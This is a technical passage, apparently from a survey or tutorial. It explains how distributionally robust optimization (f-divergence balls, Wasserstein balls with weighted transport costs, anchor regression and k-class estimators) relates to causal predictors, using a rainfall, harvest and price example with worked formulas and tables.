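Classifiers are rarely trained on the 0-1 loss because it is hard to optimize, so Hu and colleagues also study smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss. If the classifier may be any function, one solution to the robust problem predicts the most probable label at each point of the training distribution, just as ordinary training does. With a limited class of models and finite data, a stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors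 more heavily. They note that a steeper loss can bring real robustness in regression but makes training very sensitive to outliers. *Obtaining Explainable Classification Models using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical version of the problem in training classifiers made of if-then rules. Because the 0-1 loss has only two values, the algorithm kept raising and lowering the weight of the same groups of records in a cycle.

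Hu and colleagues trace the trouble to the freedom to choose a separate weight for every record. As a remedy, they ask the user to sort the training data into groups, for example by label, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection. The proportions of the groups may change within an f-divergence ball, but the distribution inside each group stays as it was. For a Pearson ball of moderate radius, the worst-case risk becomes

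R(h) + √r · (standard deviation of the group risks)

so two classifiers with the same overall error rate can now differ in robustness.

The experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the labels as groups and a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training and the unrestricted ball both had a worst-case error rate of 30.4% over changes in the label proportions. The grouped method reduced this to 19.1%, but its ordinary error rate was 18.7%, compared with 15.3% for ordinary training. It improved the worst case over ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets. Because the test used the same kind of shift that the method optimizes for, it shows that the grouped problem has a meaningful solution, but it doesn't show that label proportions are what changes in practice.

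Grouping by label does not protect against spurious features, because it holds the distribution of the features given the label fixed. A feature that is an effect of the label therefore stays as reliable as it was in training. Other groupings can do better, but *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) shows that group DRO, which minimizes the largest group risk, can fail when the groups do not reflect the spurious correlations.

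### Data that the ball cannot contain

A Kullback-Leibler or Pearson ball contains only reweightings of P0, so it can exclude interventions that set a variable to a typical value as well as an extreme one. In the three-variable example, X2 has a continuous distribution with mean 0, so the event X2 = 0 has probability zero under P0 and under every reweighting of it. The hard intervention that sets X2 to 0 is therefore at infinite divergence from P0, and no ball of finite radius contains it.

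A milder version of the problem arises when the informative records are rare. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) uses the Waterbirds dataset, which contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. The background usually matches the bird in training but need not at test time. If the two mismatch in 5% of the training photographs, raising that share to 50% by reweighting requires a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.83. If only one photograph in a thousand is a mismatch, the required radius is 2.76, and if there are none, no radius is enough. A ball of radius 2.76 around a large dataset also contains many other reweightings, including ones that concentrate on blurred or mislabelled photographs.

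Balls that can contain new data, such as those based on total variation, also ignore which features are causes. Kuhn and colleagues show that the dual form for these balls has an extra constraint involving the largest loss anywhere in the domain. The new probability mass can go wherever the loss is highest, including to combinations of X and Y that the mechanism of Y would never produce. Under squared error on an unbounded domain, every linear predictor has an infinite largest loss and therefore an infinite worst-case risk.

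### What the balls are good for

These objections concern one use of f-divergence balls, which still work well for protecting subpopulations that nobody has labelled. Duchi and Namkoong consider the set of distributions that give no record more than 1/α times its training weight. These are exactly the distributions of subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the training population. The worst-case risk over this set is the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. If a speech recognizer has a low worst-case risk at α = 0.1, it works tolerably for every accent that at least a tenth of its training speakers have, even if nobody has listed the accents.

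In one of their simulations, the effect of one feature on Y was stronger in the 5% of cases where that feature was largest. The robust fits lowered the 90th percentile of the loss and slightly raised its average. In another, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation, while the most robust method had the lowest after large rotations. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hu and colleagues, because the simulation measured the hinge loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, and not the error rate. A more cautious classifier can lower the hinge loss without lowering the error rate.

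Protecting subpopulations can even produce the causal predictor if the training data already contain the relevant interventions. Suppose a small share of the records in the three-variable example come from a period in which the effect of Y on X2 was reversed. The errors are now a mixture of normal distributions, so the result in favour of least squares no longer applies. Duchi and Namkoong prove that in such mixtures, as α goes to zero, the solution approaches the predictor with the smallest risk in the worst subpopulation, even without labels for which subpopulation each record belongs to. Here that predictor is (1, 0), with a risk of 1 in both periods. The method still responds to large losses and not to causes, so it would adapt in the same way if the unusual records came from a change in the mechanism of Y. Small values of α also make the estimate depend on few records, and Duchi and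 Namkoong prove that learning the robust predictor can require much more data as the ball grows.

The other established use is to control sampling error. If the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, the worst-case risk gives an upper confidence bound on the expected loss under the distribution that produced the data. For a small Pearson ball of radius r/n around the sample, the worst case is

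average loss + √( r · variance of the loss / n )

so minimizing it favours predictors whose average is less likely to be a product of luck. Causes are irrelevant to this task, because the test distribution is the training distribution.

Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed for lasting changes in the distribution, and they offer a causal reading of the ball. If a hidden variable U influences both X and Y, one can describe the ball as a set of interventions on the distribution of U. They call this correspondence "essentially tautological" and leave open which interventions a given ball represents.

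### Reweighting only the features

An f-divergence ball over the joint distribution lets the relation between X and Y change in implausible ways. A natural correction is to allow only covariate shift, by reweighting the features and holding the distribution of Y given X fixed. Let m(x) be the expected training loss of h among records with features x. The worst case over the features is then the same dual form with m(X) in place of L:

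inf over λ > 0 of { λ·r + λ·log E_P0[ exp(m(X)/λ) ] }

Random noise in Y no longer inflates the worst case, because m averages it out. This helps when the class of predictors is too simple for the data. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has large errors in some regions, and the reweighting improves the fit there.

For spurious features, however, the correction makes matters worse. Covariate shift leaves the best prediction from all the features unchanged, so no reweighting can favour a different predictor. In the three-variable example with normal noises, least squares has m(x) = 0.5 everywhere, and its worst-case risk stays at 0.5 at every radius. The causal predictor has

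m(x) = 0.5 + (x2 − x1)²/4

because it ignores what X2 reveals about N_Y. Its worst-case risk is 0.5 + 0.5·c(r), which at r = 0.5 is 2.07. In the joint ball of the same radius, the worst-case risk of the causal predictor was twice that of least squares. Here it is about four times as large.

These sets exclude the problem of spurious features by assuming that the distribution of the target given the features never changes. In the cause model, this assumption holds under interventions on the features, so the advantage of least squares is justified. In the effect model, it fails under any intervention on X2. A set of this kind covers years with unusual combinations of rainfall and price, but in all of them each combination still predicts the same harvest as it did in the free market.

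*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) keeps the divergence bound but applies it to one chosen variable, such as patient age. If that variable has parents in the causal graph, the bound applies to its distribution given those parents. Choosing X2 in the effect model would let the relation between Y and X2 change while the mechanism of Y stays fixed. But this requires knowing that Y is a parent of X2, which is what distinguishes the effect model from the cause model.

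## What does a Wasserstein ball protect against, and how does the transport cost change that?

A Wasserstein ball contains distributions formed by moving records rather than reweighting them, and the transport cost can differ by feature. One can therefore use knowledge of which features are effects of Y to set the costs. Most work uses the same cost for every feature. In the three-variable example, equal costs never yield the causal predictor, but suitably chosen unequal costs yield it exactly.

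### How moving records becomes a penalty

Take squared error and the Wasserstein distance with p = 2. Suppose also that only the features can move, because any change in Y has an infinite cost. This is the usual convention in regression. The worst-case risk then has a dual form, as it did for f-divergence balls:

inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γ·r² + E_P0[ sup over x′ of { ℓ(Y, h(x′)) − γ·‖x′ − X‖² } ] }

For a given γ, each record moves to the point x′ that maximizes its loss minus γ times the transport cost. The two problems are equal under weak conditions, a result called *strong duality*. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the cost is lower semicontinuous and is zero when a record doesn't move. Unlike the dual form for an f-divergence ball, this one depends on how quickly the loss changes with the features, so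 two predictors with the same training losses can have different worst-case risks.

For a linear predictor we can solve the inner problem by hand. Consider a record with error e. Moving its features a distance t changes the prediction by at most t·‖b‖, so the error can grow to |e| + t·‖b‖. Maximizing (|e| + t·‖b‖)² − γ·t² over t gives e²·γ/(γ − ‖b‖²) when γ is above ‖b‖². Averaging over the records and choosing the best γ then gives

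worst-case risk = ( √(training risk) + r·‖b‖ )²

In the worst case, every record moves along the direction of b by a distance proportional to its error, so all errors grow by the same factor.

The ball thus acts as a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians had long used such penalties to prevent overfitting. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, showed that one method that uses them, the square-root Lasso, is exactly a Wasserstein DRO problem. The square-root Lasso penalizes the sum |b1| + |b2| + ..., which corresponds to measuring how far a record moves by the largest change in any one feature.

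The following results, which do not involve causes, show that the worst-case risk and its formula also depend on the exponent p and the loss. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, note that the worst-case risk is infinite for p below 2, because squared error grows faster than the cost of moving a record. When p = ∞, every record can move by at most r, as in adversarial training. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give general conditions under which the worst case equals a penalized training loss, including for costs that may be infinite. For quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of Y instead of its mean, Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*,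 find that the slopes are those of a penalized regression, but that the intercept generally needs a separate correction for p above 1.

### Equal prices in the three-variable example

In the example, setting the derivatives of √(training risk) + r·‖b‖ to zero gives

(1 + λ)·b1 + b2 = 1

b1 + (3 + λ)·b2 = 2

where λ stands for r·√(training risk)/‖b‖. These are the equations of ridge regression, another standard penalized method, and their solution is

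b = (1 + λ, 1 + 2λ) / (λ² + 4λ + 2)

As the radius grows, λ grows, and the ratio b2/b1 = (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ) rises from 1 towards 2. Both coefficients shrink, but the one on the cause shrinks faster than the one on the spurious feature.

| Radius | b1 | b2 | b2/b1 | Training risk | Worst-case risk | Risk with X2 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
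| 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.68 | 0.74 | 1.61 | 1.99 |
| 1.58 and above | 0 | 0 | – | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At a radius of about 1.58 or more, the solution predicts zero for all feature values. The last column shows the risk after an intervention that shuffles X2. The causal predictor would still have a risk of 1, but the robust solutions stay near 2, so they give up accuracy in training and get almost no protection against this intervention.

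The causal predictor (1, 0) is not a solution at any radius. Its worst-case risk is (1 + r)², twice that of least squares, because its root training risk and the length of its coefficient vector are both √2 times as large. If the noises are normal, the formula that Stefansson and colleagues derive for general p implies the same ratio for every p from 2 to ∞.

The square-root Lasso does worse here because it removes the cause, X1, first. As the radius grows from 0 to 0.58, b1 falls from 0.5 to 0 while b2 stays at 0.5. People often use the Lasso to select features, and in this example it selects only the spurious one, X2, when the radius is between 0.58 and 1.41.

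The exact path depends on the units of measurement, because they determine which shifts in two features count as "the same distance". Rescaling both features to variance 1 lowers the transport cost of moving X2. The ratio b2/b1, in the original units, then falls from 1 towards 2/3 instead of rising towards 2. It still never reaches zero, so standardizing the data does not produce the causal predictor either.

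This is because Y responds to changes in X1 but not to changes in X2. The causal predictor's error is N_Y, and its worst case replaces X1 by X1 − r·N_Y while Y stays fixed. Rainfall would have to be lower in exactly those years when the harvest was better than rainfall could explain. No intervention on rainfall can produce this pattern, because the harvest would change too. But a decree that sets the price moves X2 and leaves Y fixed.

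Wang and colleagues give one intuition for fixing Y, which is that we trust the mechanism that produces Y from the features. But if a feature causes Y, trusting the mechanism means letting Y change when that feature changes. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) note in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* that the target should change along with a feature that has a stable relation to it, but that the target's new value is unknown. Giving changes in Y a finite transport cost doesn't solve the problem. If Y has the same unit cost as the features, the penalty becomes r·√(1 + ‖b‖²), and the solutions lie on the same path as before.

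A transport cost that weights every feature equally does make sense for measurement errors. A faulty rain gauge changes the recorded rainfall but not the harvest. Adding independent errors of variance s² to each feature raises the risk by s²·‖b‖², so small coefficients are the right protection, whether the features are causes or effects.

Worst-case *risk* includes noise that no predictor can avoid, which is a reason to minimize worst-case *regret* instead. The regret of a predictor is its risk under the test distribution minus the risk of the best linear predictor for that distribution. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) compares the two criteria for Wasserstein balls in which Y may move too. With a single target, ordinary Wasserstein DRO comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case regret that any method can guarantee over a broad class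 of problems, but with many targets its worst-case regret can exceed the best by a factor that grows with the dimension.

Neither criterion favours the causal predictor in a small ball. In the three-variable example, Nietert and Kuhn's formula gives a smallest achievable worst-case regret of about 2.35·r² for small r, or about 0.02 at r = 0.1. The causal predictor's regret is already 0.5 on the training distribution.

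### Unequal prices

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, separates the two choices that define a Wasserstein ball: the metric determines which changes are admissible, and the radius determines how far they may go. So far only the radius has varied. Now let the cost of moving a record be

w1·(x1′ − x1)² + w2·(x2′ − x2)²

With this cost the worst-case risk becomes

( √(training risk) + r·√( b1²/w1 + b2²/w2 ) )²

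as Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove for any number of features. It follows from the earlier formula by rescaling each feature by √w. The weights appear in the denominator because a feature that is expensive to move can do little damage, so its coefficient needs little restraint.

Let w1 be infinite and w2 = 1. The cause can no longer move, b1 carries no penalty, and the problem is to minimize √(training risk) + r·|b2|. For any b2 the best choice of b1 is 1 − b2, which leaves a training risk of (1 − b2)² + b2². If the best b2 is positive, it satisfies the first-order condition

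(1 − 2·b2) / √( (1 − b2)² + b2² ) = r

The left-hand side is the rate at which extra weight on X2 lowers the root training risk, and r is the rate at which it raises the penalty. The left-hand side equals 1 at b2 = 0 and falls to 0 at b2 = 0.5. For a radius below 1 the solution is therefore

b2 = ( 1 − r/√(2 − r²) ) / 2,  b1 = 1 − b2

and from radius 1 on it is exactly (1, 0), the causal predictor. The weight on X2 reaches zero at a finite radius because |b2| has a corner at zero. Negative weights are no better, since they raise both terms.

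The threshold of 1 has a simple explanation. The effect X2 is useful because it contains N_Y. Subtracting N_Y from X2 in every record costs E[N_Y²] = 1, which is exactly the budget at radius 1, and it leaves X2 = X1 + N2. This version of X2 reveals nothing about Y beyond what X1 already reveals, so no predictor, linear or not, has a risk below 1. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 everywhere in the ball, because neither X1 nor Y can move. It is therefore minimax, for the same reason as over the intervention set: the ambiguity set contains a distribution that disconnects X2 from Y. (In other models the agreement needs further conditions, such as the absence of a hidden common cause of X1 and Y.)

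Raising the transport cost on X1 only removes distributions from the ball, so the causal predictor comes from protecting against fewer distributions. The ball of the same radius with equal costs contains every distribution in the weighted ball, including the one that disconnects X2. But the larger ball's solution at radius 1 is (0.21, 0.35), because it also contains distributions in which rainfall changes and the harvest doesn't respond.

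A high but finite transport cost on X1 gives only an approximation to the infinite-cost solution. With w1 = 100, w2 = 1 and a radius of 1.33, the solution is about (0.83, 0.09). Reversing the costs is much worse. If X2 has infinite transport cost and X1 has unit cost, the solution at any radius of 0.41 or more is (0, 0.67), which uses only the effect. Its risk is 9.1 if a decree fixes X2 at 4.

### Where the costs come from

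The simplest way to set the transport cost is by judgement. Liu and colleagues use photographs of waterbirds and landbirds as an example, where a sensible ambiguity set would vary the background but not the bird. When Y is fixed, a feature should have a low transport cost if it may change *without* Y responding as it did in training. The common advice to give a low cost to features that may shift is therefore wrong if taken literally. Rainfall may shift a great deal in a changing climate, but giving it a low cost would reduce the weight on the one feature whose relation to the harvest is stable.

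Wang and colleagues derive the price from an earlier predictor θ, for example a model trained on a large, population-wide set of health records, which is to help a hospital with few patients of its own. They forbid every displacement that would change the prediction θ·x. The penalty then applies only to the part of b that is not a multiple of θ:

√(training risk) + r·(distance from b to the nearest multiple of θ)

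With θ = (1, 0), this is the same problem as with infinite w1. But an earlier predictor trained while the market was free would have θ proportional to (1, 1). Least squares then has no penalty, so it is the solution at every radius. The method preserves whatever the earlier model relied on. This suits its purpose, which is to make better use of small samples, but it doesn't protect against spurious features that both datasets share.

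Costs can also come from records of past changes. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, collect pairs of observations from before and after a shift and lower the cost of moving in the directions in which the pairs moved. The squared cost of a displacement Δ becomes

Δᵀ·(I + η·Σ)⁻¹·Δ

where Σ is the average of the products ΔΔᵀ over the observed pairs and η ≥ 0 sets the strength of the adjustment. Their aim is to reconstruct how a population moved, not to train robust predictors, but a Wasserstein ball could use the same cost. If a price decree moved only X2, by a mean square of s, then the price of moving X1 would stay at 1 and that of moving X2 would fall to 1/(1 + η·s). Pairs from ordinary years would be misleading, however, because rainfall also differs from year to year. The formula would make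 it cheap to move as well, although in the observed pairs the harvest always moved with it.

Blanchet and colleagues learn the transport cost for classification from the training data. They pair nearby records and sort the pairs by whether the two labels agree. They then choose the weights in the cost to minimize the total squared distance within same-label pairs, while keeping the total for different-label pairs above a fixed value. The resulting transport cost is higher for moving a feature that separates the labels well than for moving an uninformative one.

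They tested the method on six public datasets with between 20 and 150 training records, using 200 random splits of each. They compared it with logistic regression with a Lasso penalty, which is itself a Wasserstein DRO problem with a fixed transport cost. The learned linear cost gave a lower average test loss on all six datasets and higher accuracy on four. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 88.7% on the dataset with the most features, 56, and fell from 93.0% to 91.9% on the one with the fewest training records, 20.

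These are good results for small samples, but every test set was a random part of the same dataset as the training set, so the experiments don't test interventions. The method may even do harm under interventions, because a spurious feature is by definition informative in training. Suppose we label the harvests in the three-variable example as good or bad and count all pairs of years, not only nearby ones. X2 has a stronger correlation with Y than X1 does (0.82 against 0.71), so it separates the labels better. If we allow one weight per feature, the best weights put the whole transport cost on X2, when it should be on X1.

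*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) uses the performance of the resulting controller as the signal for learning the metric. This ties the ball more closely to the task, but feedback from a system whose mechanisms haven't changed has the same limitation as the labels.

**Learning from differences between environments.** Liu and colleagues use data from several environments, which can reveal that a relation is unstable. Their method, *stable adversarial learning*, gives each feature a weight of at least 1 and alternates between two steps. The first trains a predictor against the worst case in the weighted Wasserstein ball. The second adjusts the weights to reduce

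average loss over the environments + α·(largest difference in loss between two environments)

where α sets the importance of stability. If the effect of Y on X2 differs between environments, a predictor that relies on X2 has unequal losses. Raising the cost of moving X1 shifts weight from X2 to X1 and makes the losses more equal.

Their first experiment resembles the three-variable example. The target is Y = 5·S + S² + noise, and V is an effect of Y, with V = α′·Y + noise. In the training data, α′ = 1 in 180 records and α′ = −0.1 in 20 others. In the test environments, α′ ranges from −2 to 2. As the radius grew, training with equal transport weights shrank the coefficients of both S and V, and its average error stayed well above that of ordinary training. With learned weights, the coefficient of V fell and that of S hardly changed.

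A larger simulation had five stable features and five effects of the target, with three training environments and seven test environments in which the effects were less and less informative. One of the rival methods was invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. The prediction errors, averaged over 15 runs, were:

| Method | First training environment | Last test environment |
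|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.281 | 0.824 |
| Wasserstein ball, equal prices | 0.282 | 1.165 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| Wasserstein ball, learned prices | 0.324 | 0.458 |

With equal transport costs, training against the Wasserstein ball did worse than ordinary training. This fits the calculation above, in which the relative weight on the effect rises with the radius. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the method, since the smallest radius Liu and colleagues tried for it was 1, and a radius near zero would have matched ordinary training.

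On real data, they predicted house prices in King County, in the United States, from 17 features. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and tested on houses from six construction periods up to 2015. Training with the learned transport cost gave the lowest average error and the smallest variation between periods, but somewhat higher errors on the oldest houses, which resembled the training data.

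The results on images were weaker. In a version of the MNIST digits, each image's colour matched its label in most of the training data, and this relationship was reversed in the test data. Test accuracy was 8.5% for ordinary training, 48% for equal transport costs, 51% for invariant risk minimization and 57% for learned transport costs. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier that recognized every digit would have reached about 80%, because a fifth of the labels were flipped at random. Here, learning the transport costs mostly stopped the classifier from relying on colour but did little to make it recognize the digits.

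Equal losses are also an imperfect sign of a stable relation. Suppose the variance of N_Y is 1 in one country and 2 in another, and nothing else differs. The causal predictor then has risks of 1 and 2, while least squares has risks of 0.5 and 0.75. Because the least squares risks are both lower and closer together, the second step of the method would select least squares for any value of α. And if the mechanism of X2 never changes between the training environments, we can't tell from their losses that it might change elsewhere.

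### The objection that the cost carries all the causal knowledge

A critic could say that the weighted ball reaches the causal predictor only because someone has already marked X1 as the cause. The effect model and the cause model have the same joint distribution, so with the same cost they also have the same Wasserstein ball and the same solution. Infinite w1 gives (1, 0) in both, but leaving out X2 is a mistake in the cause model, where X2 is a cause of Y. Anyone who knows which model is true could decide whether to include X2 without optimizing over distributions. Liu and colleagues concede that it is hard to design a practical ambiguity set without prior knowledge or structural assumptions.

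The objection is correct about where the knowledge comes from, but it applies to every method, because the training distribution alone is not enough to distinguish the two models. Specifying a set of interventions on a causal graph requires the same knowledge in another form. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes methods that learn the graph from data, but these need further assumptions or data, as learned transport costs do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes applying the transport cost to changes in the noise variables of a causal model, which requires knowing more of the model than a list of transport costs does.

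Unlike dropping X2, the weighted ball can represent limited distrust of a feature. At a radius of 0.5, with X1 fixed, the solution is (0.69, 0.31). Its risk is 0.57 in training and at most 0.83 anywhere in the ball. The risk of least squares can reach 0.92 in the same ball, and the causal predictor has a risk of 1 throughout. A farmer who expects the government to interfere with prices only a little should therefore reduce the weight on the price but not ignore it. If the farmer mistakenly assigns an infinite transport cost to both rainfall and price, nothing can move, and the solution is least squares again.

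## What if interventions have limited strength?

A weighted Wasserstein ball can represent limited distrust of a feature, but the user has to set a transport cost for each feature. Training data often contain traces of past disturbances, such as differences between districts, years or experimental batches, that show which variables tend to shift and by how much. *Anchor regression*, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses these traces to build its ambiguity set. The user chooses a single number, which sets how much stronger future disturbances may be than those in training.

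### Anchors and the penalty

An *anchor* is a variable that affects the system while nothing in the system affects it. In the harvest example it could be the district where a farm lies. The training data must include the anchors, but the test data need not, because the predictor doesn't use them. The model is linear:

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + ε + M·A

Here H denotes the hidden variables, A the anchors, and ε noise independent of A. The matrix B contains the effects of the variables on one another, and M contains the effects of the anchors, which may act on the features, the hidden variables or Y itself. All variables have mean zero. In the test data, a shift v replaces M·A and propagates through the same equations.

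Let R = Y − X·b be the error of a linear predictor b, and let R_A be the part of this error that a linear regression on the anchors explains. Anchor regression minimizes

E[(R − R_A)²] + γ·E[R_A²]

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the training risk, so the solution is ordinary least squares. A larger γ further penalizes predictors that tend to overestimate in some districts and underestimate in others. At γ = 0 only the errors within districts count.

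### The penalized loss is a worst-case risk

The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that, for every b,

E[(R − R_A)²] + γ·E[R_A²]  =  sup { E_v[(Y − X·b)²] : v·vᵀ ⪯ γ·M·E[A·Aᵀ]·Mᵀ }

For matrices P and Q, P ⪯ Q means that wᵀ·P·w ≤ wᵀ·Q·w for every vector w. The condition on v therefore limits the squared shift in every direction to γ times the average squared shift that the anchors produced in that direction in training.

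The proof is short. Because the model is linear, one can solve it for X and Y and write the prediction error as w·(ε + v), where the vector w depends on b and B but not on v. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so

E_v[(Y − X·b)²] = E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)²

The condition on v bounds the last term by γ·E[(w·M·A)²], and a shift proportional to M·E[A·Aᵀ]·Mᵀ·w attains this bound. In training, M·A replaces v, so the anchors explain R_A = w·M·A and leave R − R_A = w·ε. Substituting these gives the left-hand side of the theorem.

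If the shift may be random, the distribution whose shifts are √γ times as large as in training is the worst case for every predictor. With f-divergence and Wasserstein balls, by contrast, each predictor has its own worst case. Having a single worst case for all predictors makes the method easy to compute. With districts as anchors, one multiplies each district's average of every variable by √γ, leaves each farm's deviation from the original average unchanged, and runs least squares on the result.

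The objective can also be interpreted without a causal model. If X, Y and a single anchor are jointly normal, then at γ = 3.84 the objective equals the 95th percentile of the expected loss across the anchor's values.

### An example with a hidden common cause

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the hidden-variable model used earlier, to which they add an anchor A that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability:

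X := A + H + N_X

Y := X + 2·H + N_Y

The error of a predictor b·X is (1 − b)·A + (3 − b)·H + (1 − b)·N_X + N_Y, so anchor regression minimizes

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ·(1 − b)²

and the solution is b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). The ambiguity set contains all shifts of X by at most √γ in either direction.

| γ | Coefficient b | Risk without a shift | Worst case, shifts up to √5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
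| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| ∞ (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same risk however far X shifts, but if shifts are no larger than √5, about 2.24, the solution for γ = 5 has a lower worst-case risk. If the size of the shift is known, then among the last three rows, least squares has the lowest risk for shifts below 1.48, the solution for γ = 5 for shifts between 1.48 and 3.46, and the causal coefficient for larger shifts.

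### The anchors decide the directions

This path ends at the causal effect only because the anchor acts on X alone. If the anchor shifted H instead, the coefficient would rise from 2 towards 3, the value that cancels H, and move away from the causal effect.

The three-variable example, with its cause X1 and effect X2, shows the same dependence. Add an anchor of variance 1 to one of its three assignments:

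| Variable that the anchor shifts | Penalty | Solution (b1, b2) | Limit for large γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | γ·(1 − b1 − b2)² | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Y | γ·(1 − b2)² | (1, 1 + γ)/(2 + γ) | (0, 1) |
| X2 | γ·b2² | (1 + γ, 1)/(2 + γ) | (1, 0) |

If the districts differ only in climate, the anchor shifts rainfall, and least squares already protects against larger shifts in rainfall. If they differ in soil quality, which affects the harvest directly, anchor regression moves weight from rainfall to the price. Only an anchor that shifts the price, such as the cost of carting grain to market, leads to the causal predictor. If three independent anchors of equal strength shift all three variables, the total penalty is γ times the original training risk, so least squares is optimal at every γ.

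In the first row, the solution does not depend on γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this *anchor stability*. They prove that stable coefficients are causal effects if, among other conditions, every feature has an anchor acting on it. That condition fails here because no anchor acts on X2, and the stable coefficients (0.5, 0.5) are not causal effects.

A single anchor that moves several variables protects only against shifts that move them in the same proportions. In one example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, an anchor raises X1 by 1 and a hidden variable by 2, so the ambiguity set is a line segment containing only shifts in which the hidden variable moves twice as far as X1. Adding a second anchor that acts on X1 alone turns the segment into an ellipse. More anchors cover more directions, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors whose shifts will not recur make the predictor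 too conservative.

### Comparison with a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball with equal transport costs extends in every direction, and its penalty grows with the size of b. The anchor set extends only in the directions the anchors moved the training data, and its penalty depends only on the part of the error that the anchors explain. A large coefficient is not penalized if it keeps that part small.

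The two penalties can move a coefficient in opposite directions. If H lowers Y in the example above, so that Y := X − 2·H + N_Y, least squares gives X a coefficient of 0.33, because the hidden variable H masks most of X's effect. Anchor regression raises the coefficient towards the causal effect of 1 as γ grows. The Wasserstein ball shrinks it towards 0 as the radius grows, partly because it shifts X without the change in Y that would follow.

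The anchor set is weaker in one respect than the weighted Wasserstein ball, which can remove the dependence between X2 and Y once its radius reaches 1. Anchor shifts are independent of the noise, so they never remove it. Anchor regression with an anchor on X2 therefore approaches the causal coefficients (1, 0) as γ grows but doesn't reach them at any finite γ. Its worst-case risk is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is below the causal predictor's risk of 1 for every finite γ.

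Restricting the set to observed directions is also risky. If the price of grain never moved independently of the harvest in any recorded district or year, no anchor acts on X2, and a price decree lies outside the set no matter how large γ is.

### Instruments, k-class estimators and PULSE

Econometricians had been using the same formula since the 1950s for a different purpose. An *instrument* is an anchor that affects Y only through the features and has no connection with the hidden variables. *Two-stage least squares* estimates causal effects from the part of the variation in the features that the instruments explain. The *k-class estimators* of Henri Theil combine it with ordinary least squares by minimizing

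(1 − κ)·E[R²] + κ·E[R_A²]

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2020) shows that the k-class estimator with κ between 0 and 1 is anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ). The solution for γ = 5 in the table is the k-class estimator with κ = 0.8. Statisticians normally let κ approach 1 as the sample grows, because otherwise the estimate does not converge to the causal effect. The link to anchor regression gives a reason to keep κ below 1, because the estimate is then minimax for shifts of limited size, even when the data cannot identify the causal effect.

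Jakobsen and Peters keep the same set of shifts but enlarge the class of predictors to include those that use some of the anchors as features. This can remove the need for a compromise. In the example with H, if A is also available at test time, the predictor 2·X − A has a risk of 3 under every shift of A. Least squares on X and A gives this predictor.

Their own estimator, PULSE, chooses κ from the data. It tests whether the errors from candidate coefficients are uncorrelated with the anchors and, among the coefficients that the test does not reject, selects those with the smallest training error. Jakobsen and Peters prove that the result is the k-class estimator closest to least squares that passes the test. With little data, the test rejects few candidates, so the estimate stays near least squares, which varies less from sample to sample. As data accumulates, the test becomes stricter,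 and the estimate converges to the causal effect if that effect is identifiable. PULSE therefore protects against larger shifts as the sample grows, whereas a ball that protects against sampling error shrinks. The minimax theorem covers only a κ fixed in advance, so its guarantee does not extend to PULSE.

### Anchors that nobody recorded

The variables that differ most between populations may be missing from the data. A hospital may not know its patients' smoking habits, which affect both their current health and their later outcomes, but it may have a questionnaire that measures them with error. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, study what happens when such a noisy proxy W takes the place of the anchor. For one anchor of variance 1, the mean square of the shifts in the set falls from γ to

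1 + (γ − 1)·ρ

where ρ is the share of the variance of W that comes from A. At γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the example with H behaves as if γ were 3, and b is 1.40 instead of 1.29. Its worst-case risk for shifts up to √5 is 4.52, not much above the optimal 4.43. At ρ = 0.1 it is 5.07, slightly worse than the causal coefficient.

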